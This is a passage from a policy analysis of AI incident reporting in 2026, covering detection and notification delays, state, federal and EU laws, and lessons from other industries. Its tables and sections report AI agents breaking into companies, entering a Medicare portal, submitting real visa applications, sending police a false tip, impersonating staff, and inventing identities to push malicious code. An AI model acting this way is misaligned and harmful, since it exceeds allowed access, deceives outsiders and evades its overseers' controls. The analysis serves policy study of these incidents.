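AI developers in the United States had even less legal duty to report incidents. In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Most of what the public and the government learned in 2026 therefore depended on someone deciding to tell them.

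Detection delay is the time from an event until the company discovers it. Notification delay is the time from that discovery until the company tells the people affected or the government. The table gives both where the dates are known.

| Incident | When it happened | Who detected it | Detection delay | Notification delay | Who heard from the company | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
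| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI | About 8 weeks | About 4 weeks | Services Australia | Public by September 24; ministers released OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 11 days from the agents' first internet access to OpenAI's alarm | About 1 day | Hugging Face; the EU's AI Office | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
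| Claude models break into three companies during cybersecurity tests | – | Anthropic | – | – | – | Anthropic |
| Gemini breaks into three companies during an outside lab's test | – | – | – | Nearly 2 months to tell the public | – | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| Agents take 17 unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's tests | By August 4 | UK AISI | – | None: the tester was a government body | – | UK AISI |
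| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | – | – | US government | Anthropic, in October |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic | At least 7 weeks | Under 3 weeks | Philadelphia police | Anthropic, in October |
| Agents run by Trajectory Labs probe Epoch AI's website | October | – | – | – | – | Both organizations, in mid-November |

Dashes mark missing dates or details. Reuters, for example, reported the three Anthropic break-ins without saying when the company found them or whom it told. Only the Medicare portal, Hugging Face and police tip cases have enough dates to separate the two delays.

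### Where the time went

The Medicare case is the best documented. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and OpenAI's own account, the agent entered the portal on June 18. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and tests because of the Hugging Face incident. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare payments, on September 10, 84 days after the entry and about 26 days after discovering it.

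OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating before it wrote to the agency, and admitted that it should have passed on its early findings. The agent had used no private account or password, so someone else might have found the same way in during the nearly four weeks that OpenAI knew about the weakness and had not told the agency. The industry says short deadlines force companies to report causes before they know them, but a two-line warning that made no claim about the cause would have been enough for Services Australia to start checking.

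The email also went to the wrong place. OpenAI sent it to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach.

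Prompt notice is of limited use if nobody in government is responsible for acting on it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He was right, but his own government then took 12 days to ask its first question, almost half as long as OpenAI had taken to write. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal further delays and worries in Canberra.

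Anthropic took longer to detect an incident in Philadelphia than to report it. A model it was testing sent the city's police a false tip in July. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the model sent the tip on July 31, detection took at least seven weeks, while notification took less than three weeks and perhaps only a few days. The police criticized a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident.

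In both cases, most of the delay came before the company detected the incident. If OpenAI and Anthropic had reported the incidents on the day they found out, Australia would still have heard about eight weeks late and Philadelphia at least seven weeks late. The July incident looks similar on a shorter scale, with 11 days until detection and about one more until the company reported it.

Detection delay depends partly on how hard a company chooses to look. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only when it searched its old records, which no US law required it to do. Much of the routine monitoring is automated. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read (reported in Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls,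 independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

It is harder to tell how quickly Anthropic reported its model's visa applications. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete applications, some in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government, and made it public in October, about five months after the first applications. If it had caught the May applications promptly, it might have prevented the ones in August.

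### Who would have found out anyway?

A company has little to gain by hiding an incident it expects to become public. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that this expectation does more than any law to make companies disclose. The argument rests on an October test in which Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice went back to the live one.

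Both organizations published accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should get consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterward. Neely concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect. Each also knew that the other could publish.

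Google's case fits this explanation well. Its Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside lab's test, and Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. It did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public before OpenAI said anything.

The Medicare, visa and police incidents fit less well with the idea that developers disclose only what is about to leak. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have known that a model was responsible, but both companies came forward. Without disclosure, the police in Philadelphia would probably still have no explanation for the tip they received. These incidents are the best evidence in the 2026 record for voluntary reporting.

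The three disclosures are limited evidence that companies will report incidents voluntarily. All three came after July, when members of Congress and state attorneys general were already pressing OpenAI for records and another discovery by outsiders would have been damaging. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in October, which gave it its own reasons to disclose bad news early. Neither point shows that the companies would have stayed silent under less pressure, but nobody has yet observed how they behave under less pressure with agents this capable.

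### Incidents that nobody outside hears about

Every incident in the table affected somebody outside the company or institute running the agents, but control incidents don't always do that. The warning signs at OpenAI between May and early July stayed inside the company, and the public learned of them only because OpenAI had to explain what happened at Hugging Face.

The table is a biased sample because an incident that stays inside a company becomes known only if the company tells someone, whereas an outside victim may notice something and complain or publish. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, rather than through the reporting systems that some jurisdictions already have.

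Estimates of how many incidents the public doesn't know about vary too widely to be of much use. According to Johnson, many researchers at the frontier companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. If they are roughly right, the public knows of only a small fraction. But they were guessing, and most of the escapes they had in mind may have been brief and harmless.

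A company may know of an incident and not report it, or it may never have noticed the incident, and these two problems call for different remedies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after the July incident, developers quickly identified similar ones at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This suggests that at least some incidents went unreported before July because nobody had looked for them. Punishing companies for concealment would not have revealed those incidents sooner, and it might have given companies a reason to avoid looking.

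Matias and Zhang are more worried about incidents that involve no frontier developer. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to the next. Their worm changed its strategy as it spread. If a downloaded model misbehaves on a user's own machine, the company that trained it has no logs and nothing to report. Reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would therefore miss these incidents, even if the companies disclosed everything they knew.

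### The ten federal practices

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on what agents can do. 2. Get staff and procedures ready for an incident. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for behavior nobody expected. 4. Check that the monitoring works and protect it from interference. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Contain or stop the agents. |
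| Recover | 7. Test and improve the barriers before letting agents run again. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Reporting also depends on the earlier stages, because a company cannot report what it missed or explain what it did not record. The agencies advise companies to give agents only the access they need, to run drills and to work with independent auditors. Hoefer notes that the document also calls for logs that are hard to tamper with, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root cause analysis.

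Practices 8 to 10 sensibly treat affected parties, the government and the public as separate audiences, because they need different things at different times. Services Australia needed to know immediately which page had a weakness. Other developers need to know what kind of test produced the behavior, which may take weeks to establish. The public can usually wait until the weakness is closed. OpenAI held back until it could send a complete account, which made Services Australia wait for details that mattered mainly to investigators.

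For practice 9, the agencies offer channels through which companies can share information about incidents and near-misses with all three of them. Including near-misses goes further than the Frontier Model Forum would. No law requires companies to use the channels, and companies have considerable freedom to decide what to use them for. The agencies ask each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores, and add that some practices may apply only to more severe incidents. They list a severity scale as future work. Two companies could therefore score the same incident differently and both believe they had followed the guidance.

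The agencies have not described the scope consistently either. The joint document counts a control incident whether or not it affects an outsider. But in its October 20 announcement of the document, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the announcement could reasonably leave out an incident that stayed on its own network, which is the kind least likely to become known otherwise.

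In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) also argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed." The list of practices partly supports this claim, because all ten are tasks for the organization running the agents. A hospital or police department that an agent has tricked or broken into therefore depends on that organization to carry out practice 8.

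The agencies ask companies to create channels through which affected outsiders can report incidents to the companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have used one in July, when OpenAI first wrote as an ordinary customer. But a victim has to know whom to contact. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents it was dealing with, and the police in Philadelphia had only a tip. GovAI recommends that the law require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, which would let a victim make contact first instead of waiting for a notice. Without better tracing, practice 8 protects victims only when the developer has noticed the incident and decides to act.

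### The White House demand

The White House has used stronger language. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose any incident with their models "immediately" and to remedy any harm without delay. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for AI companies to alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and similar events. The agencies published their ten practices the next day.

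Hoefer, who describes this sequence, sees the two efforts as having different scopes. The task force is interested in advanced-model incidents generally, including break-ins and jailbreaks, while the ten practices deal only with control incidents. A single event can fall under both. If an agent breaks into another company during a test, its developer would have to consider three agencies under the voluntary practices and a Pentagon official's process. Unless that process settles which of them comes first, companies may have as much trouble working out whom to tell in Washington as OpenAI had in Canberra.

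The task force's "immediately" standard can apply only once a company knows about an incident. In the police case, Anthropic could have met it by calling in late September, but the tip would still have been about two months old. Requiring speed would help more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew about the incident but stayed silent for 26 days, and it would help even more if a preliminary notice counted.

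The demand followed an incident that the company had reported itself, which is the pattern Arnold and Llerena warned about. A developer watching Anthropic in October might have concluded that it was safer to say nothing, or that the White House would be much angrier to learn of an incident from someone else. Anthropic's experience is consistent with either conclusion. The reports that companies file over the next year should give a better idea of which one they drew.

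### What data would settle the question

An increase in voluntary reports will not by itself show whether companies report enough. If the number doubles in 2027, agents may be misbehaving more often, or companies may be looking harder or reporting more of what they find. The Hive figure was informative because the FBI had counted the victims whether or not they reported the attack.

An auditor could do something similar for AI. It would draw a random sample of a developer's test runs, search the logs for control incidents, and check which of them the developer had already found and which of those it had reported. This would show how often the developer missed incidents and how often it found them but didn't report them. Fifty incidents that the developer knew about would be enough for a rough estimate. If it had reported ten of them, its true reporting rate would probably lie between about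 11 and 33 percent, so the auditor could rule out that the developer reports most of what it finds. Finding 50 could still mean reading a great many transcripts, and the auditor would need the developer's permission or a legal power to see them.

Outside researchers could provide a rougher check without that access. Reuters reported that they had identified further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI-linked agents. Suppose a developer had found 40 incidents and outsiders had found 20, with ten on both lists. The developer would have found half of the outsiders' incidents. If those were a fair sample of all incidents, the developer would have found about half of the total, which would be around 80. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But outsiders see only incidents that leave some public trace, so the method would miss those that stay inside a company.

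Both methods depend on records that developers may not keep. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve, and that reporting cover near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas that need further work.

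An easier improvement would be for every report to say when the event happened, when the company discovered it and when the company first told anyone outside. Only three of the eight incidents in the table have all three dates. With these dates for a few dozen incidents, officials could see whether notification delays shrink once Michael's process is running and once new state laws take effect in January 2027. They could also see whether detection delays shrink, which neither a demand for immediate disclosure nor a deadline that starts at discovery would achieve by itself.

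## Would a legal duty to report have caught these incidents?

CIRCIA, which became law in March 2022 after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, would replace voluntary reporting with a legal duty. An organization that runs critical infrastructure would have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

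The duty would cover hospitals, communications providers, certain defense contractors and the larger organizations in 16 sectors. Frank Balonis, an executive at the security company Kiteworks, estimates that this is about 316,000 organizations (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*). CISA could subpoena organizations that don't report, and the government could take them to court. Under the draft rule, covered organizations would also have to keep logs and other evidence for two years.

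In return, Congress exempted companies' reports from freedom of information requests and barred the government from using them as evidence in enforcement actions. Balonis points out that these protections cover only the report, not the incident itself or anything a company hands over under subpoena. A company that reports on time would therefore be better off than one that waits for CISA to ask.

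No company has yet had to obey these rules. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then missed later targets. The final rule reached the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino. Many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower scope and less paperwork. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

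More than four and a half years after its passage, CIRCIA offers no evidence on whether compulsory reporting works, but it does show that leaving the details to an agency can cause a long delay. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to set the details for AI. A legislature could avoid a similar delay by writing a usable definition and deadline into the law and letting the agency revise them later.

CIRCIA would probably have done little about the July incident even if it had been in force. It requires the organization that was attacked to report, and in July that was mainly Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement, and any report it filed that week would have described an unknown attacker.

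### Laws for AI developers

The newer AI laws require the company that built the model to report incidents. Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applied to that year's incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three define a reportable event the same way, and Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028.

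The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. It has applied since August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with Article 55.

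The main US federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 55 and code | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations |
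| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident," three of which require actual harm | Same as California | A serious incident, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure | The same four kinds, only one of which requires actual harm |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
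| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

The Machine Herald's *Policy & Regulation* attributes New York's 72-hour deadline to an amendment of March 27, 2026. All of these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident.

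The laws also keep the reports confidential to some degree. California exempts them from its public records law. The EU requires officials to keep business secrets, and Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share reports with countries such as the United States under confidentiality agreements. Under the FRONTIER Act, only staff with a specific need to know could see a report, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies and could also sue. Arnold and Llerena worry that governments will keep too much from each other. Some state laws restrict what officials can pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models, so a national security warning could stay in a state office that cannot act on it.

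The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries as of August 31 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near-misses.

The FRONTIER Act may not pass soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of a September 17 report (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the FRONTIER Act has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

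The FRONTIER Act would also end the state reporting rules if passed. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* lists a single national standard among the bill's purposes, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the bill would displace.

### The July incident, trigger by trigger

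Arnold and Llerena tested the state laws' shared definition on the Hugging Face case. A developer must report if any one of these things happens:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that the damage exceeds $1 billion.
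3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk."

The July incident injured nobody and caused only limited financial loss, so the first three triggers do not apply. OpenAI may well have lost control of its agents, but the third trigger also requires an injury. The remaining trigger is deception, which has three elements.

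**Did the agents deceive OpenAI?** They got around OpenAI's restrictions and looked for stolen material that would help them pass its test. A state could call that deception, but OpenAI could answer that the agents used every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had exchanged messages when they were meant to work alone. This shows that they evaded a control, but not necessarily that they deceived anyone.

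**Was it outside a test designed to bring out the behavior?** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and apparently did not expect the agents to attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met.

**Did it demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking ability raises the risk of a catastrophe somewhat, but so do most improvements in AI models. A state has a better argument now than it had in July, because of the later finding that about 700 agents joined the attack. The state would still have to connect a break-in at a software company with the possibility of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

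A report is due only if all three elements are present. Suppose a company's lawyer puts the chances at 60 percent for the first, 80 percent for the second and 30 percent for the third, and treats them as independent. With these invented numbers, the chance that the law requires a report is about 14 percent. A definition can therefore leave out most incidents even when each of its elements seems reasonable.

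A report under these laws would also have come too late to help. OpenAI's responders linked their agents to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company told the public on July 21. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, and New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, on July 23. Arnold and Llerena add that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, and OpenAI's blog post already gave more than that.

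### The same test for two other incidents

In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal. The incident also injured nobody, so it does not meet the first three triggers. It probably does not meet the fourth either, because that trigger's first element is deception of the developer, and nothing public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. Under the state definition, OpenAI could have chosen not to report the incident.

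In the second case, from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. This was some of the plainest deception in the 2026 record, but the fourth trigger covers only deception against the developer, and the agent lied to the maintainer. Because the government institute was running the agent, the developer also might not have known about the incident until the institute told it. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police would fall outside the fourth trigger too, because it misled the police rather than the developer.

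| State trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Malicious code in UK tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, with injury | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic harm | No | No | No, the maintainer refused |
| Loss of control, with injury | No injury | No injury | No injury |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | Probably not | No, an outsider was the target |

California's law therefore probably required none of these reports, and the New York and Illinois laws will not require them for similar incidents in 2027. The laws' reporting deadlines make little difference for incidents that their definitions exclude.

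### What a wider trigger would change

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the four categories but removes the injury requirement from the first and third, so "loss of control" of a frontier model is reportable even without an injury. The reporting period starts when the developer has learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

A legal duty to report could have brought the government into the July case before the break-in. OpenAI's staff had seen three warnings, and each would have started a 72-hour reporting deadline.

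| What OpenAI's staff saw | Report due | Time before the July 11 break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reaching the internet without permission, late May | By early June | More than five weeks |
| Alert of June 27 | June 30 | 11 days |
| Alert of July 5 | July 8 | 3 days |

OpenAI might not have sent any of these reports. The bill does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could switch off at any time, even if the agent had gone somewhere it should not have. The staff who handled the June alert thought it was minor. The bill's test depends on the facts the company had learned, not on what its staff concluded from them, but a court might have to decide whether a company had learned something when one team knew half of it and another knew the rest.

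If OpenAI had owed a report on June 30 and first disclosed the events on July 21, the maximum penalty would have been about $21 million. That is modest for companies in the bill's top tier, which have revenue above $5 billion over three years. The prospect of an injunction or a public lawsuit is likely to matter more to them.

In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule would have saved only about 23 of the 84 days between the intrusion and OpenAI's email to Services Australia on September 10. A federal report would have been due around August 18, but it would have gone to the US Commerce Department, which would then have had to alert Australia. The bill's incident reports go to the Under Secretary and, if lives are at risk, to the police, but not to the victim.

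An earlier bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), deals more directly with near-misses. Members introduced it on June 25, before the Hugging Face incident, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. One of its reporting triggers covers cases where only luck, such as a third party's conduct or a user's lack of skill or intent, prevented serious harm to national security or public safety. The case of the maintainer who refused the malicious code fits this trigger well, because none of the developer's safeguards stopped the agent. The developer could still dispute whether the code would have caused serious harm.

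A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21 would instead create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI could have used such a system in June, but only if its staff had first considered the alert important.

A law could also reach more events by covering training, testing and internal use, as GovAI recommends. It would need to make developers keep their records too, because OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in records about two months old. EU law requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would have been long enough in that case. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. They also note that the EU rules do not specify which details a log must contain. They propose recording an agent's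 tools, level of autonomy and use of memory, since investigators cannot reconstruct all of this afterward.

### Too many reports, too soon

The Frontier Model Forum's warning about too many reports is a stronger objection to a duty this broad. By one estimate, near-misses in healthcare happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If the same ratio held for AI, the eight incidents in the previous section's table would imply as many as 2,400 near-misses, or between six and seven a day. But the reports would come from a handful of companies, and many would be about the same kind of test, whereas CIRCIA would cover some 316,000 organizations. A law could also let developers combine minor events in a monthly report, so that only serious ones would need immediate attention.

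The Forum's worry about rushed explanations is easier to address, because a law can require only the brief first notice that Arnold and Llerena propose. The FRONTIER Act's initial report would contain the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, plus anything the Under Secretary adds by regulation. The report would not have to identify a root cause unless the Under Secretary required one, and the developer could amend it later. The EU's Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report.

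An official who receives a short notice has to ask for the rest, and the company may be slow to answer. CIRCIA would let CISA issue a subpoena in this situation. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such power for the Under Secretary, although the largest developers would have to give licensed outside assessors access to their records. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the bill, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office."

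### What nine other industries have learned

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) provides the broadest comparison, covering how the United States handles incident reports in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim chose the systems to illustrate different designs, so their review shows what is common and what has gone wrong, but it cannot measure which design works best.

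Compulsory reporting in these industries usually covers severe harm, such as a death, a serious injury or an aircraft collision. The state AI laws take the same approach, which can produce a great deal of information. According to one analysis, about 90 percent of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database come from manufacturers that had to file them. Wei and Heim think a phased duty, with a prompt notice and later amendments, may be appropriate for severe AI incidents.

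The most direct evidence that a duty to report changes behavior comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. Companies may have protected data better because they did not want to report losing it. If AI developers responded similarly, a duty could prevent some incidents even if officials did nothing with the reports. But complaints are an indirect measure, and a developer might instead respond by looking less hard for incidents.

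Kesari also found a loophole that resembles the one in the state AI laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, reasoning that a thief could not read it. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also stolen the key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Car manufacturers also took advantage of vague wording. When federal safety officials asked for documents about defects, manufacturers denied that the problems were defects or had anything to do with safety. One later recalled cars for the same problem.

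These cases support the industry's demand for precise definitions, but not narrow ones. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is both narrow and vague, which gives a company two reasons not to report. A rule such as "report any agent that reaches the internet from a test environment meant to prevent it" would be broader and much easier to apply, and it would have covered the events of late May.

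Evidence from the nine industries supports the Frontier Model Forum more strongly on near-misses. Most systems for reporting them are voluntary, and researchers agree that a company or worker who reports one should not face punishment. Near-miss reports are useful because severe accidents are too rare to learn much from. In one hospital study, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. A law that required reports only after an injury would miss most of the available evidence. But Wei and Heim think near-miss reports could be compulsory, and nuclear operators already have to report some failures that hurt nobody. A legislature could punish developers for hiding near-misses but not for the near-misses themselves.

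Supporters of a voluntary channel usually cite aviation. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation staff have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The reports have revealed hazards that officials would not otherwise have learned about.

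Railroads tried to copy aviation's reporting system and largely failed. NASA runs the railroad system too, and also promises confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality therefore cannot be the whole explanation for aviation's success. The FAA had involved the industry in designing the aviation system from the beginning, and it runs some of its other voluntary programs together with labor unions.

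Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation, because developers compete closely, keep technical details secret and have almost no unions. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have joined its exchange, a much higher participation rate than the railroads had. But a company that shares information with five competitors may still not want to share it with a government that can sue the company.

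Members of the public are unlikely to fill the gap. In a European survey, consumers who had a problem with a product told the seller or service provider 81 percent of the time and a government agency 10 percent of the time. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report an incident to the Under Secretary, who would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public. Victims who do not realize an AI agent was involved would also have little reason to file a report.

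### What would show that a duty works

Kesari could compare states that had a reporting rule with states that did not, because each state has many companies and consumers. Researchers cannot make the same comparison for AI within the United States, because the same few developers will be subject to the California, New York and Illinois laws at once and cannot easily behave differently in states without such laws.

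A comparison with Europe is more promising. The EU's code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July incident. The duty may have prompted that report, although OpenAI might have told the office anyway. If the same companies regularly tell European officials about the same incidents before they tell American ones, the legal duty is a likely reason. If they tell both at the same time, the duty probably adds little.

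Officials could also count how many reports contain new information. A report that arrives after the company's own blog post has little value, even if it meets the deadline. For each incident that becomes public, officials could check whether anyone had reported an earlier event of the same kind. OpenAI had three such events before the break-in at Hugging Face. In a case like that, an effective duty should lead to at least one of the earlier events being reported.

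High reporting rates are possible when everyone knows what to report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. By comparison, about 20 percent of Hive's victims went to law enforcement. At least ten channels besides the main one contributed reports of the aircraft collisions, which made it possible to check the reports against one another. AI developers are unlikely to get close to 91 percent, because a bird strike is easier to recognize than an AI incident and less likely to embarrass anyone.

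Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an annual, anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. In 2026, agents from three leading developers broke into other organizations' systems. If the summary for that year contains no incidents, either the law's definition of a critical safety incident excluded nearly everything the law was meant to reveal, or companies ignored the law. If the summary contains incidents that nobody outside the companies knew about, the law will have worked better than Arnold and Llerena expected.

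## Do legal protections make companies share more?

A government can also leave reporting voluntary and remove some of its legal risks. The United States has tried this in cybersecurity since the late 1990s, long enough to check how companies responded.

In May 1998, President Clinton issued a directive encouraging each major industry to set up an information sharing and analysis center, where competing firms could exchange warnings about attacks. Banks opened theirs the next year. A presidential directive cannot change anyone's liability, so members still bore the legal risk of sharing.

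In the 2002 law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Congress added legal protection for information about the security of critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give the department. Officials may not release this information under public-records laws. If a company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. This did little for companies that wanted to warn each other. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress passed the 2015 Act after hearing from interested parties that they needed a protected way to share information with the government and each other.

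In August 2021, CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which it plans for major attacks with technology and security companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and exchanges information with them during attacks. The Collaborative added no new legal protection, so its members still rely on the older laws.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Suppose a bank discovers that an intruder got in through a flaw in its payroll software. The bank must first check that what it wants to share is a "cyber threat indicator." The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines this as information necessary to describe or identify things such as a security flaw, a method of getting past a security control, signs that someone is probing a system, or the harm an incident caused. The bank could share the flaw, the intruder's technique and a description of the stolen files. It could also share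 a "defensive measure," such as a filter that blocks the attack.

Next, the bank must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets it do this by hand or with software, and requires it to remove only what it knows, at the time of sharing, to be about a specific person. The bank would have to remove a customer's name in a stolen file, for example, but could leave in the email address that the intruder used to trick an employee.

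The bank may then send the indicator to other companies or to the government to protect computer systems. Under the U.S. Code, the Act does not require companies to share an indicator or act on one. If the bank does share, it gets the protections below. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* summarizes two of them, the exemption from federal freedom of information requests and the safeguard for legal privilege.

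| Risk to the company | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
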